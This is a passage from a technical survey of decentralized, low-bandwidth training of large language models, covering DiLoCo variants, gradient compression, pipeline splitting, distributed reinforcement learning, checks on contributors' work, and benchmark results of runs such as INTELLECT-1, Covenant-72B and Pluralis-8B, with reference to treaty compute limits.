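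The 400-fold reduction in data is consistent with exchanging data 100 times less often and sending numbers a quarter of the size, which implies that the conventional run sent 16-bit numbers.

Streaming DiLoCo also reduces the required bandwidth about a hundredfold. Douillard and colleagues simulated how fast the links must be to keep chips busy 95% of the time. For models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 gigabits a second, while conventional training needed 100, 200 and 300 gigabits a second, respectively. Larger models did not need faster links with Streaming DiLoCo, because the computation in each step grows faster than the data to exchange, which leaves more time for the transfer.

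Developers may not get the full benefit of this, since they usually train a larger model on more chips, which shortens each step again. INTELLECT-1's replicas trained for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes exchanging data. Epoch AI estimated that exchanging data while training continued would allow a model two to three times as large over the same connections, or five times as large if the extra chips were ignored.

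The evidence for Streaming DiLoCo was narrower than the paper's phrase "distributed free lunch" suggests. The main training runs used only two replicas and models of at most 4 billion parameters, and the bandwidth figures came from a simulator that ignored the links inside each site.

Later work has also shown that the parts of the method depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which presents a variant meant to reduce waiting, tested overlapping on its own, without fragments or 4-bit numbers. Training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model broke down after about 900 steps with a five-step delay, and after about 500 steps with Streaming DiLoCo's own settings. The researchers concluded that exchanging the model in fragments keeps training stable when updates arrive late. They also found that five steps of overlap saved almost no time on the slow links they considered.

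### Decoupled DiLoCo

In DiLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo, every replica must take the same number of steps before an exchange. One slow replica delays all the others, and one broken replica can stop the run. Several groups have loosened this requirement since 2024. The most developed result is Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), which removes the fixed schedule.

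The main concern was hardware failure rather than slow links. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 150,000 chips has a failure about every three and a half minutes, and a cluster of 1.2 million about every 26 seconds. In conventional training, each failure interrupts the whole cluster.

In Decoupled DiLoCo, the replicas do not communicate with one another in normal operation. Each trains continuously and reports its progress to a central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared weights. When a fragment is due for merging, the synchronizer works as follows:

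1. It waits until a minimum number of replicas, the quorum, have reported. In most of the experiments the quorum was a single replica.
2. It then waits a little longer for others to report. This grace period has to fit into the time that would otherwise go unused:

$$\text{spare time} = \tau \times \text{step time} - (\text{time to reach quorum} + \text{time to synchronize})$$

3. It collects the fragment from every replica that has reported and leaves out the rest.
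4. It merges these copies, giving more weight to replicas that have done more work since their last update:

$$w = \text{tokens processed} \times \frac{\text{tokens processed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

5. It takes an outer step with Nesterov momentum and sends the new fragment to the replicas, which adopt it and continue.

Under this formula, if two replicas use the same batch size but one has taken half as many steps, it gets half the other's weight. If it has instead taken the same number of steps with batches half as large, it gets a quarter, because it has processed half as many tokens and a step based on fewer tokens is less reliable. A replica that isn't running gets no weight. When it returns after a long failure, it copies the current state from a working replica.

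Merging more replicas also shrinks the update to the shared weights. Douillard, Rush and colleagues observed that the pseudo-gradients of different replicas point nearly at right angles to one another. The average of *M* such pseudo-gradients is shorter than each of them by a factor of √*M*, so 16 replicas would move the shared weights only a quarter as far as one. Every change in the number of replicas would then require new settings for the outer optimizer. The researchers instead averaged the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the step about the same size. With 16 replicas, this greatly improved the model.

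### Failures, mixed chips and real distances

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested Decoupled DiLoCo by training on thousands of real chips and removing groups of them as often as failures would occur in a much larger cluster. They compared it with a conventional system that can drop broken chips and continue with the rest. With 1.2 million simulated chips, the conventional system used 58% of its available chip time for useful training, while Decoupled DiLoCo with eight replicas used 88%.

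Decoupled DiLoCo and the conventional system produced about equally good models. After training on a trillion tokens under these conditions, a 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests with Decoupled DiLoCo and 69.7% with the conventional system. On image tests, the averages were 58.6% and 59.4%. Results were also similar for models of up to 9 billion parameters without simulated failures, and for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token.

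However, Douillard, Rush and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Acker and others in which a version of DiLoCo produced worse models than conventional training. In their own comparison after further training, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored much higher than the conventionally trained model on school mathematics (35.4% against 23.8%) but lower on a broad test of knowledge (18.6% against 21.4%). Differences that large in both directions make it hard to draw conclusions from one model of each kind.

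To test mixed hardware, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model using eight replicas, half on one generation of Google's TPU chips and half on another. The slowest replicas were 18% slower than the fastest, and they added further random variation in speed.

| Rule for merging | Chip time used | Text tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight replicas | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
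| Merge as soon as one reports | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Merge after one reports and a grace period | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

When the synchronizer never waited for more replicas to finish, the chips stayed fully busy but the model was much worse, because each merge usually included only one replica's work. A short wait restored the model's quality without losing any chip time.

Another experiment added spare capacity partway through a run, as an operator might do at night when other demand is low. Increasing the number of replicas from 4 to 16 for half the total computation cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for the conventional method. Smaller additions made the conventional run slower, because reorganising it took more time than the extra chips saved. Older chips and temporary capacity can therefore contribute to a large run, which widens the range of hardware that could matter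 to a regulator.

The design still assumes much faster links than a home connection. The replicas synchronize each fragment every 24 steps, so they exchange about twenty times as much data as they would if they synchronized every 500 steps, as in Epoch AI's example. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. That is 30 to 80 times the speed of a typical home upload, but the company says existing internet connections between data centres can reach it fairly easily. The run is good evidence that one operator can combine distant sites without building a special network between them. It is weaker evidence that volunteers could train a model together, because they would have slower connections and would all depend on whoever ran the synchronizer.

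Other researchers have tried to remove that kind of dependence or improve other parts of the algorithm. According to the survey of related work by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, NoLoCo (2025) avoids averaging all replicas, HALoS (2025) merges replicas in a hierarchy to reduce traffic between regions, and MuLoCo (2025) replaces AdamW with a newer optimizer called Muon. Several other variants focus on shrinking the pseudo-gradient. Four bits per number may be near the limit for simple rounding, since Decoupled DiLoCo's models became unacceptably worse with two bits or one.

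## Compression, splitting the model, and reinforcement learning over slow links

DiLoCo saves communication by exchanging data less often. Replicas can also send much less in each exchange if they keep track of what each message leaves out and send it later. Compression alone does not help a node that is too small to hold the model, so other researchers have split single replicas across several nodes. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach existing models to reason, needs much less communication between most of its machines even without these techniques.

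### Compression and error feedback

Quantization means writing each number in fewer bits. A two-bit code can distinguish only four values, so the sender might divide the numbers into four ranges, replace each number with the code for its range, and send the average of each range along with the codes. The receiver then uses those averages in place of the original numbers. Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers. In its most common form, top-k, the sender sends only the *k* numbers furthest from zero, and the receiver treats the rest as zero.

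With top-k alone, a weight whose pseudo-gradient is small but always points the same way never changes, because the sender leaves it out every time. Error feedback corrects this. Each replica keeps a running total of what it has not yet sent, adds it to the next pseudo-gradient, and chooses the largest numbers from the sum.

Suppose a replica can send only one number per round, and the pseudo-gradients of three weights are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.08 in every round. The table shows how much is waiting to be sent for each weight.

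| Round | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.08 | A, 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.16 | A, 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.24 | B, 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.32 | A, 1.00 |

The replica sends nothing for weight C until round 8, when it sends 0.64, the total from all eight rounds. Without error feedback, the replica would send only A every time, and B and C would stay at their starting values. Error feedback delays some updates and uses memory to store a record as large as the model.

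### DeMo

Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024), in *DeMo*, found a way to avoid the extra memory. Their method, developed at Nous Research, uses the momentum that many optimizers already store. At every training step:

1. Each replica adds its new gradient to its own momentum, without exchanging either.
2. It cuts the momentum into blocks of 64 by 64 numbers and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, using the same transform as JPEG images.
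3. It sends the *k* largest wave coefficients of each block and subtracts what it sent from its momentum. Whatever remains is the record of what it has not sent.
4. The replicas add up the coefficients they receive, reverse the transform and update their weights.

When Peng and colleagues left out the subtraction, the replicas kept sending the same few entries and the model got worse, as one would expect from the example above.

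The DeMo paper tested its method on models with 300 million and 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. For the smaller model, DeMo sent 7.5 megabytes per step instead of 637, or 85 times less. For the larger one, it sent 55 megabytes instead of 2,417, or 44 times less, and the model scored 47% on HellaSwag against 43% for conventional training with AdamW. With only one coefficient per block, DeMo sent about 700 times less, but the HellaSwag score fell to 41%. In these main comparisons, AdamW ran with a recommended learning rate, because searching for the best one over full runs would have cost too much. DeMo's apparent lead in quality may therefore be partly due to AdamW's untuned learning rate.

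DeMo still exchanges data at every step. On a slow connection, each exchange also costs a delay that does not shrink with the message.

### SparseLoCo

Early attempts to combine top-k with DiLoCo's rare exchanges, including one by Douillard and colleagues, did badly. In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to DiLoCo's outer momentum, which works poorly with top-k. They also found that error feedback can replace the momentum, since both carry part of earlier pseudo-gradients into later rounds.

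A few small tests support this explanation. Removing DiLoCo's outer momentum raised the prediction error from 2.760 to 2.868. The error was 2.759 when each replica kept its own momentum, and 2.761 when each replica also removed the largest quarter of that momentum after every round, much as error feedback does.

Their method, SparseLoCo, therefore drops the outer momentum. With *e* for a replica's record of unsent changes and Δ for its pseudo-gradient, each replica calculates:

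$$e \leftarrow \beta e + \Delta$$

$$\text{message} = Q(\text{Top-}k(e))$$

$$e \leftarrow e - \text{message}$$

*Q* rounds to two bits, and β, set to 0.95, makes old leftovers fade. The replicas average the messages and subtract the result from the shared weights. Two bits are enough here because the record also stores the rounding error, although they were too few for Decoupled DiLoCo.

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model, using eight replicas and 10 billion tokens. The totals below are the size of each message multiplied by the number of exchanges.

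| Method | Share of numbers sent | Exchanges | Size of each | Total sent per replica | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (AdamW) | 100% | 2,445 | 1.02 GB | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, every 15 steps | 100% | 163 | 512 MB | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 2,445 | 10 MB | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| DeMo | 3.12% | 2,445 | 40 MB | 98 GB | 2.86 |
| SparseLoCo, every 15 steps | 0.78% | 163 | 5.5 MB | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |
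| SparseLoCo, every 15 steps | 3.12% | 163 | 17 MB | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

At the higher setting, SparseLoCo almost matched conventional training while sending about 1/900 as much data. At the lower setting it did worse than DiLoCo, so whether it beats DiLoCo depends on how much it sends. DeMo looks much weaker here than in tests by its developers, Peng and colleagues. It also got slightly worse when it sent more, whereas they saw small gains, so these settings may not have suited it. Each group was comparing its own method with a competitor's.

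In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used SparseLoCo at a much larger scale, on a model with 72 billion parameters and up to 20 replicas that exchanged data every 30 steps. Each replica sent 64 numbers from every block of 4,096. Each number took two bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so the 64 numbers took 896 bits. The full block at 32-bit precision would take 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Because positions account for 12 of every 14 bits sent, rounding the values further would save very little.

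The replicas trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds on the exchange, which kept the chips busy 94.5% of the time. Lidin and colleagues say this assumes at most 500 megabits a second down and 110 up for each node, but those speeds seem too slow for a 70-second exchange. Each replica's message is about 2 gigabytes and would take more than two minutes to upload at 110 megabits a second. Downloading the messages of 19 other replicas at 500 megabits a second would take ten minutes. The stated limits may apply to each of a node's eight GPUs, in which case the whole node needed a download speed of about 4 gigabits a second.

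The ten minutes also point to a weakness of sparse messages. Different replicas send different entries, so in this design every replica downloads every other replica's message, and the amount each one downloads grows with the number of replicas. A central server that added the messages up first would reduce this amount, but the run would then depend on that server.

### Splitting one replica across several nodes

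Every method so far requires each node to hold a whole replica, because each replica works alone between exchanges. At 32-bit precision, the weights and AdamW's averages for about 100 billion parameters would fill a node at the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100s, leaving no room for gradients or intermediate results. Lower precision would make room for a somewhat larger model. To train a model several times larger on such nodes, a developer would have to split each replica across them.

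In pipeline parallelism, each node holds a few consecutive layers of the model. The first node runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second, which continues from there. After the last layer, the nodes pass gradients back in reverse order. To reduce waiting, the nodes work on several small batches at once, but some are still idle at the beginning and end of each step.

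Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023), in *SWARM Parallelism*, argued that this method gets easier over slow links as models grow. Sending an *n* × *n* block of activations takes time in proportion to *n*², but multiplying it by an *n* × *n* layer takes time in proportion to *n*³. They called this the square-cube law. For each token, the main layers of a language model follow the same pattern:

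$$\text{computation} \propto \text{width}^2, \qquad \text{communication} \propto \text{width}$$

A model's width is the number of activations per token. Doubling it quadruples each layer's computation but only doubles the data sent, so the same chips need a link only half as fast. The benefit is smaller for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, because the attention computation itself grows only in proportion to width. Faster chips also cancel some of the benefit because they finish the computation sooner.

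The traffic is still large despite the favourable trend. Activations have to cross the network for every token, and a pipeline cannot skip exchanges as DiLoCo does. Covenant-72B has a width of 8,192 and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. If 20 pipelines had shared that work, a node in the middle of one would have had to upload about 1.8 petabytes of 16-bit activations and gradients, which would take four and a half years at 100 megabits a second.

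SWARM deals mainly with a different weakness, which is that one slow or broken node holds up a whole pipeline. Several nodes hold each set of layers, and the software sends each small batch to one with spare capacity, so nodes receive work in proportion to their speed. If a node disappears, its neighbours use another with the same layers. Nodes can also switch to a part of the model that is short of capacity, after downloading the current weights for it. Ryabinin and colleagues used SWARM to train a model on low-power GPUs with network speeds below 200 megabits a second. The model's layers shared weights, so it had only 1 billion distinct parameters, compared with about 13 billion without sharing. The nodes also compressed the data they sent to 8 bits.

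### What accumulates along the chain

Compressing activations is riskier than compressing pseudo-gradients. A replica that rounds a pseudo-gradient can add the rounding error to the next one it sends. In a pipeline, the next node uses the rounded activations immediately, so its own output is slightly wrong. If every stage made the error it received 10% larger, an error from the first of 32 stages would be 19 times as large by the last. Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Subspace Networks*, proved that such errors can grow exponentially with depth if the weights and activations are large enough. They also tried top-k and a related method at 100-fold compression on a model with only eight layers, and the model didn't learn properly with either. Rounding, which can shrink a 16-bit number at most 16-fold, also failed.

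The researchers, who work at Pluralis, got round the problem by changing the model so that compression loses nothing. They first released the method as Protocol Models. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running total, which starts as a list of numbers representing the token. Pluralis restricts every layer's additions to the same small subspace, a limited set of directions that all nodes know. Similarly, if a point in three dimensions can move only along a known line, one number is enough to give its position instead of three.

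If *X* is the running total, *X*₀ the fixed part of the token's starting value and *U* the list of shared directions, a node sends

$$Z = (X - X_0)\,U$$

and the next node recovers the original exactly:

$$X = Z\,U^{\top} + X_0$$

The receiver has the batch's tokens, so it looks up *X*₀ itself. With 4,096 activations per token and 40 shared directions, the message is about 100 times smaller. Gradients sent back along the pipeline shrink in the same way. A modified version of AdamW keeps the weights within the subspace, and every 500 steps the nodes adjust the directions slightly to fit what the model is learning. In Pluralis's tests, these steps increased computing time by about 1% and memory use by 400 megabytes.

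| Model with 2 billion parameters | Link speed | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100 gigabits a second | 603 |
| Uncompressed | 80 megabits a second | 36 |
| Subspace compression | 80 megabits a second | 592 |

After 12 hours, the compressed model had a perplexity of 23.01 on Wikipedia text, against 23.08 for the uncompressed model on fast links. In a larger test, Ramasinghe and colleagues split an 8-billion-parameter model into 32 stages across four regions, with links of 60 to 350 megabits a second. The compressed version trained as fast as it would on machines in a single region, while the uncompressed version was 13 times slower. The main speed tests used low-end GPUs, which need less data per second than H100s to stay busy.

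Although recovery is exact, a model confined to 40 directions might learn less. Pluralis reports no such effect, even for a 640-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens. But *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports higher prediction error when subspace compression is combined with SparseLoCo. For a 512-million-parameter model, eightfold compression raised the error by 3.8%, and roughly 100-fold compression raised it by 8.1%. Leaving half of the replicas uncompressed reduced these increases to 3.3% and 7.4%.

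The two results come from different conditions. Obeidi's replicas took 50 steps between exchanges, which gives distortions time to build up. Obeidi's model was also narrower, so 100-fold compression left it 16 directions instead of 40. If larger models do tolerate the restriction better, that would help Pluralis's case. The Covenant AI researchers behind this test have a competing method, but they had strong reason to want the combination to work. For eightfold compression, they calculated that a 70-billion-parameter model split into four stages could keep its chips busy over 97% of the time on links of 100 megabits to 1 gigabit a second.

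Newer papers disagree about how settled these methods are. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls decentralized pipeline training "now well established" and cites a public run that used subspace compression. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) argues that the compression method used in that run interferes too much with how the model learns, and proposes that each stage learn its own compression during training.

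### Reinforcement learning with slightly old weights

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Generating attempts is easy to spread across distant machines because each machine needs the current weights and a problem, returns text, and exchanges no data with the other machines generating attempts. It also needs no memory for gradients or an optimizer's running averages.

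*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used this division to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors around the world generated attempts at mathematics and coding problems, while Prime Intellect ran the trainer on its own trusted cluster. Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 at each of 256 problems. At 10,000 tokens each, these would come to only about 160 megabytes of text. Generation took roughly 4.5 times as much computation as training, so most of the computation was easy to spread across distant machines.

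The larger transfers go the other way, from the trainer to the contributors. After each round, the trainer had to send every contributor 62 gigabytes of new weights, which took 14 minutes on average. In synchronous training, the contributors would wait for these weights before generating more attempts. INTELLECT-2 instead used asynchronous training, in which contributors keep working with the weights they have, so the trainer learned from attempts by a version of the model at least two rounds old. In an earlier test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a delay of up to four rounds made no visible difference to the rewards. But that model was small and its answers were short, and training can tolerate only so much delay, because the more outdated the model that produced an attempt, the less useful the attempt is for improving the current one.

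*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that most of the weight traffic is unnecessary. The trainer stores weights at 32-bit precision, but contributors use 16-bit copies, and reinforcement learning changes weights in very small steps. A weight of 0.1 has to move by about 0.0004 before its 16-bit copy changes. A typical step moves it by 0.000003, so a change in the copy can take more than a hundred steps. In models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, about 99% of the 16-bit weights therefore stay the same from one step to the next.

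Sending only the changed weights still gives contributors an exact copy of the model. In a live run over the internet with 7-billion-parameter models, this reduced the average message from 14 gigabytes to 108 megabytes, a factor of 130. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports a reduction of about 100 times from the same idea, also without loss. A similar reduction would cut INTELLECT-2's 14-minute weight transfer to under ten seconds. It would not carry over to ordinary pre-training, where weights change in much larger steps. Covenant-72B's peak learning rate, for example, was 40 times the one in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests.

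The trainer is harder to disperse. Miahi and Belilovsky split it among four workers using DiLoCo with sparsification and error feedback, and the resulting models were about as good as those trained with DiLoCo alone. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each message shrank from 30.5 to 1.8 gigabytes. But the workers could take only four to eight steps between exchanges, because the attempts they were learning from went out of date. Keeping the chips busy 90% of the time would still require about 2.6 gigabits a second, far more than a home connection provides.

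### Checking other people's work

An open network has to deal with contributors who send careless or dishonest work to collect a reward. Attempts at a problem are fairly easy to check, because a program can test whether the answer is right and a separate check can establish whether the contributor used the assigned model.

INTELLECT-2 did this with a method described in *TOPLOC* (2025). As the contributor's machine generates an answer, it regularly records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values. A trusted machine then runs the finished text through the same model and compares fingerprints. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the model produces text one token at a time but can process finished text all at once. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change to the model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. Jaghouar and colleagues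 added checks that contributors had not picked easy problems or cut answers short to save computing time. They could check just a random sample of answers, because contributors did not know which ones would be included.

There is no known correct answer to check a pseudo-gradient against. Repeating the contributor's training would verify it, but would take as much computation as the original training. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet, which applies a contribution to the model and measures whether predictions on a small batch of text improve. Gauntlet also compares the improvement on the contributor's assigned text with the improvement on other text. A contributor who copied someone else's work will tend to show more improvement on the other text and get a negative score. The network also scales each contribution to a typical size so that no contributor can dominate the average.

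These tests measure whether a contribution is useful, but they don't prove that the contributor did the assigned work. A harmful change that also improved general predictions might well pass. Covenant-72B had about 24 active contributors at a time and used the work of 17 on average, partly because it capped the number used at 20 and partly because some submissions failed the tests.

### Which techniques have worked together

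Researchers have tested many of these techniques in pairs, but rarely all in one place.

| Work | Infrequent, compressed exchange between replicas | Replica split over slow links | Dispersed reinforcement learning | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidin and colleagues | Yes | No | No | 72 billion |
| Ryabinin and colleagues | Compressed, but at every update | Yes | No | 1 billion (shared weights) |
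| Ramasinghe and colleagues | No | Yes | No | 8 billion |
| Obeidi and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in simulation | No | 1 billion |
| Jaghouar and colleagues | No | No | Attempts only | 32 billion |
| Miahi and Belilovsky, live run | No | No | Attempts only | 7 billion |
| Miahi and Belilovsky, separate test | Yes | No | Trainer split among four workers | 7 billion |

Covenant-72B went furthest in combining compression, infrequent exchanges and untrusted contributors, but every contributor needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips to hold a replica, and the developers did the final fine-tuning offline. None of these runs took a model from random weights through reinforcement learning on dispersed machines. A model too large for any single node would need replicas that are split across nodes and also exchange data infrequently. The only evidence here for that combination comes from Obeidi's simulations,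 which used models at least 70 times smaller than Covenant-72B.

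## What has been trained this way, and how far it falls short

Three groups have each claimed the largest pre-training run on dispersed hardware. Pre-training is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict general text. Nous Research claimed the record for Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, in *The Next Phase of Psyche*. Lidin and colleagues claimed it for Covenant-72B, and Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, claimed it for a 100-billion-parameter model that his company, Macrocosmos, began training in 2026.

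Parameter counts alone are a misleading measure of these runs. Macrocosmos's Orion-100B has the most parameters, but training Covenant-72B took a thousand times as much text and about 700 times as much computation. Even the largest dispersed runs used about a thousandth as much computation as Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025.

### INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a 42-day training run in October and November 2024. Thirty contributors, both companies and individuals, supplied nodes of eight H100s each, half the treaty draft's limit of 16. The run began with four nodes and grew to as many as 14, or 112 chips, in up to eight data centres in North America, Europe and Asia. The connections between them carried between 500 megabits and 4 gigabits a second.

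The nodes exchanged pseudo-gradients every 100 steps, or about every 38 minutes. How long they then had to wait depended mostly on distance:

| Location of the nodes | Median exchange | Share of time spent computing | Share of the chips' nominal speed used |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange, for comparison | None | 100% | 43.3% |
| United States | 103 seconds | 95.7% | 41.4% |
| United States and Europe | 382 seconds | 85.6% | 37.1% |
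| United States, Europe and Asia | 469 seconds | 83.0% | 36.0% |

The run lost about 4% of its computing time when split within one country and 17% when spread over three continents. Neither figure includes any harm to the model from merging replicas so rarely.

Fast connections sometimes became slow for no apparent reason, so the software kept measuring them and changing the order in which nodes passed data along. A new node took 30 to 60 minutes to download the current state of the model, and the team chose to pause all the other nodes during the download. When four of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the team went back to a saved copy.

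Covenant-72B's nodes each had at least eight B200s, making them newer and more powerful than INTELLECT-1's, and at least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without the approval that INTELLECT-1 had required. But Cruz points out that eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent in mid-2026, so hardly anyone could afford to join.

The settings that Lidin and colleagues report suggest that the run took roughly 80 days, not counting interruptions. Each node processed about 12 million tokens per round, so the average of 17 nodes together processed about 200 million. At that rate, reaching 1.1 trillion tokens would take some 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each. Renting the nodes for 80 days at Cruz's price would cost about $1.6 million, which a start-up could easily afford.

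Relying on volunteers affected the training. Fewer nodes took part than the developers had planned for, so they had to shrink the step size over a longer schedule. Late in the run, the model stopped improving until they reduced the outer step from 1 to 0.65. Permission to join was decentralized, with a blockchain coordinating the participants and their rewards, but the pseudo-gradients passed through storage accounts at one company, Cloudflare.

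### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues ran the same seven tests on three dispersed models and three conventional ones. The table gives each model's average score and its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers each. The FLOP figures follow from the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Training | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | MMLU | Average of seven tests |
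|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% | 49.0% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% | 57.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7% | 61.3% |
| K2 | Data centre | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% | 69.3% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% | 69.6% |
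| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% | 71.3% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2, an open model from the LLM360 project, with slightly less computation. It came within two points of Meta's Llama 2 70B with a little over half the computation. This is the best result so far for a model trained over the internet, but it is weak evidence that dispersal does not reduce quality. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to select better training text, which could have made up for any quality Covenant-72B lost to its sparse exchanges. Lidin and colleagues accept that the comparison is not fully controlled.

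The fine-tuned chat version of Covenant-72B scored higher than K2's chat version on a test of following instructions (64.7% to 45.5%) but lower on school mathematics (63.9% to 79.0%).

INTELLECT-1's performance is harder to judge. Jaghouar and colleagues tested it with worked examples in the prompt, and it scored 37.5% on MMLU. Meta's first LLaMA models, trained on the same number of tokens, scored 35.1% with 7 billion parameters and 46.9% with 13 billion. On HellaSwag, INTELLECT-1 scored 72%, below both. Epoch AI rates its general ability at about the level of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a much smaller model from around the same time that took a similar amount of computation to train. Epoch AI concludes that the loss from dispersal was modest.

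After the dispersed stage, the developers fine-tuned the model, partly on the outputs of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained on 16,384 H100s. They also merged many candidate versions. The finished chat model's score on school mathematics rose from 8% to 39%, and its MMLU score rose to 50%. A model trained on a small network can evidently gain ability from one trained in a very large conventional run, if the larger model's owner releases it.

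Consilience did very badly. It scored slightly below the 25% that guessing would give on MMLU, and Llama 2 7B beat it on all seven tests with less than a third of the computation. One possible reason is that Nous Research never finished training it. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous said the run had proved that its network could train a large model and that it would now move "from provability to performance", but it didn't say that training was complete. The Psyche Foundation's model list for 2025 shows that the main Consilience checkpoint was last updated on 14 August, and that a series of models with 4 billion parameters followed. Those small models fit Nous's stated plan to compare mixtures of training data next.

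Even the amount of computation used is uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP for the three largest dispersed runs it knew of in December 2025. Of the three, only Consilience could plausibly have reached the upper figure, and only if it trained on 2.5 trillion tokens rather than 1.2 trillion. In that case it used more computation than Covenant-72B, which makes its scores look even worse.

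Training the same model both conventionally and across dispersed nodes would settle much of this, though few groups can afford it. Nous Research did so on a smaller scale with Hermes 4.3, training it once conventionally and once on 24 nodes of its Psyche network. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* reports that the Psyche run stayed stable and averaged 144,000 tokens a second.

### Runs on consumer hardware

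Both INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B needed contributors with data-centre servers. Pluralis splits each replica of the model across many nodes, so it can use gaming cards in people's homes. Snewin reports in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* that more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs helped to train Node0-7.5B in Pluralis's first public run, in September 2025. Some had connections as slow as 80 megabits a second.

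The run used many machines but did little training. Pluralis, in *What is Agora?*, gives a total of 36.6 billion tokens, which comes to about 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Eight H100s at 40% of their nominal speed could do that in six days. Failures were also frequent. In some rounds a node averaged its update with only a tenth of its peers. The team let the copies of the model drift apart and corrected them later, because retrying every failed exchange would have taken too long.

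The next run went much better. *AGORA* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. The network consisted of 330 contributor nodes, mostly consumer GPUs, and a small set of nodes that Pluralis ran itself. Although nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, the network processed about 170,000 tokens a second, and the model's final error was close to that of a conventional reference run. Comparison with a reference run is better evidence of quality than comparison with somebody else's older model, but 8.6 billion parameters is far from the frontier.

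For each unit of computing power, the network processed text at 63% of the rate of a conventional H100 server, which is good for home connections. Avraham and colleagues give a rate of 4.2 tokens a second for every trillion operations a second of pooled hardware. The whole network processed 170,000 tokens a second, so it amounted to about 40 H100-equivalents. Around 25 H100s in a data centre could have done the same work in the same time.

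Contributors may have supplied only a small part of even that. A snapshot of the live dashboard shows Pluralis itself operating 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%, equivalent to two or three H100s. The network was smaller then, so the snapshot may come from early in the run, and the share may well have changed. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that the 330 contributor nodes did equal shares of the work.

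Pluralis also kept considerable control. Its software gives each worker only one stage of the model, which Avraham and colleagues describe as a way to prevent any one party from holding the full weights. Yet a single service controlled which machines could join, and other services hosted by Pluralis saved copies of the model during training. A regulator would therefore have known to direct questions about this run to Pluralis.

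In September 2026 Pluralis trained a larger model, Pluralis-13B, but on only 62.4 billion tokens. The run tested a new design in which workers pass data directly to one another rather than through a central set of coordinating machines. It took about a fifth of the computation used to train Pluralis-8B.

### A hundred billion parameters for two days

Orion-100B is the most extreme attempt so far to train a large model on small nodes. Cruz reports that Macrocosmos divided the model into 16 stages and gave each stage three nodes, each with a single Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Macrocosmos obtained all 48 nodes from several providers, in five US data centres, so the run involved no volunteers or consumer cards. The median node could upload at 856 megabits a second.

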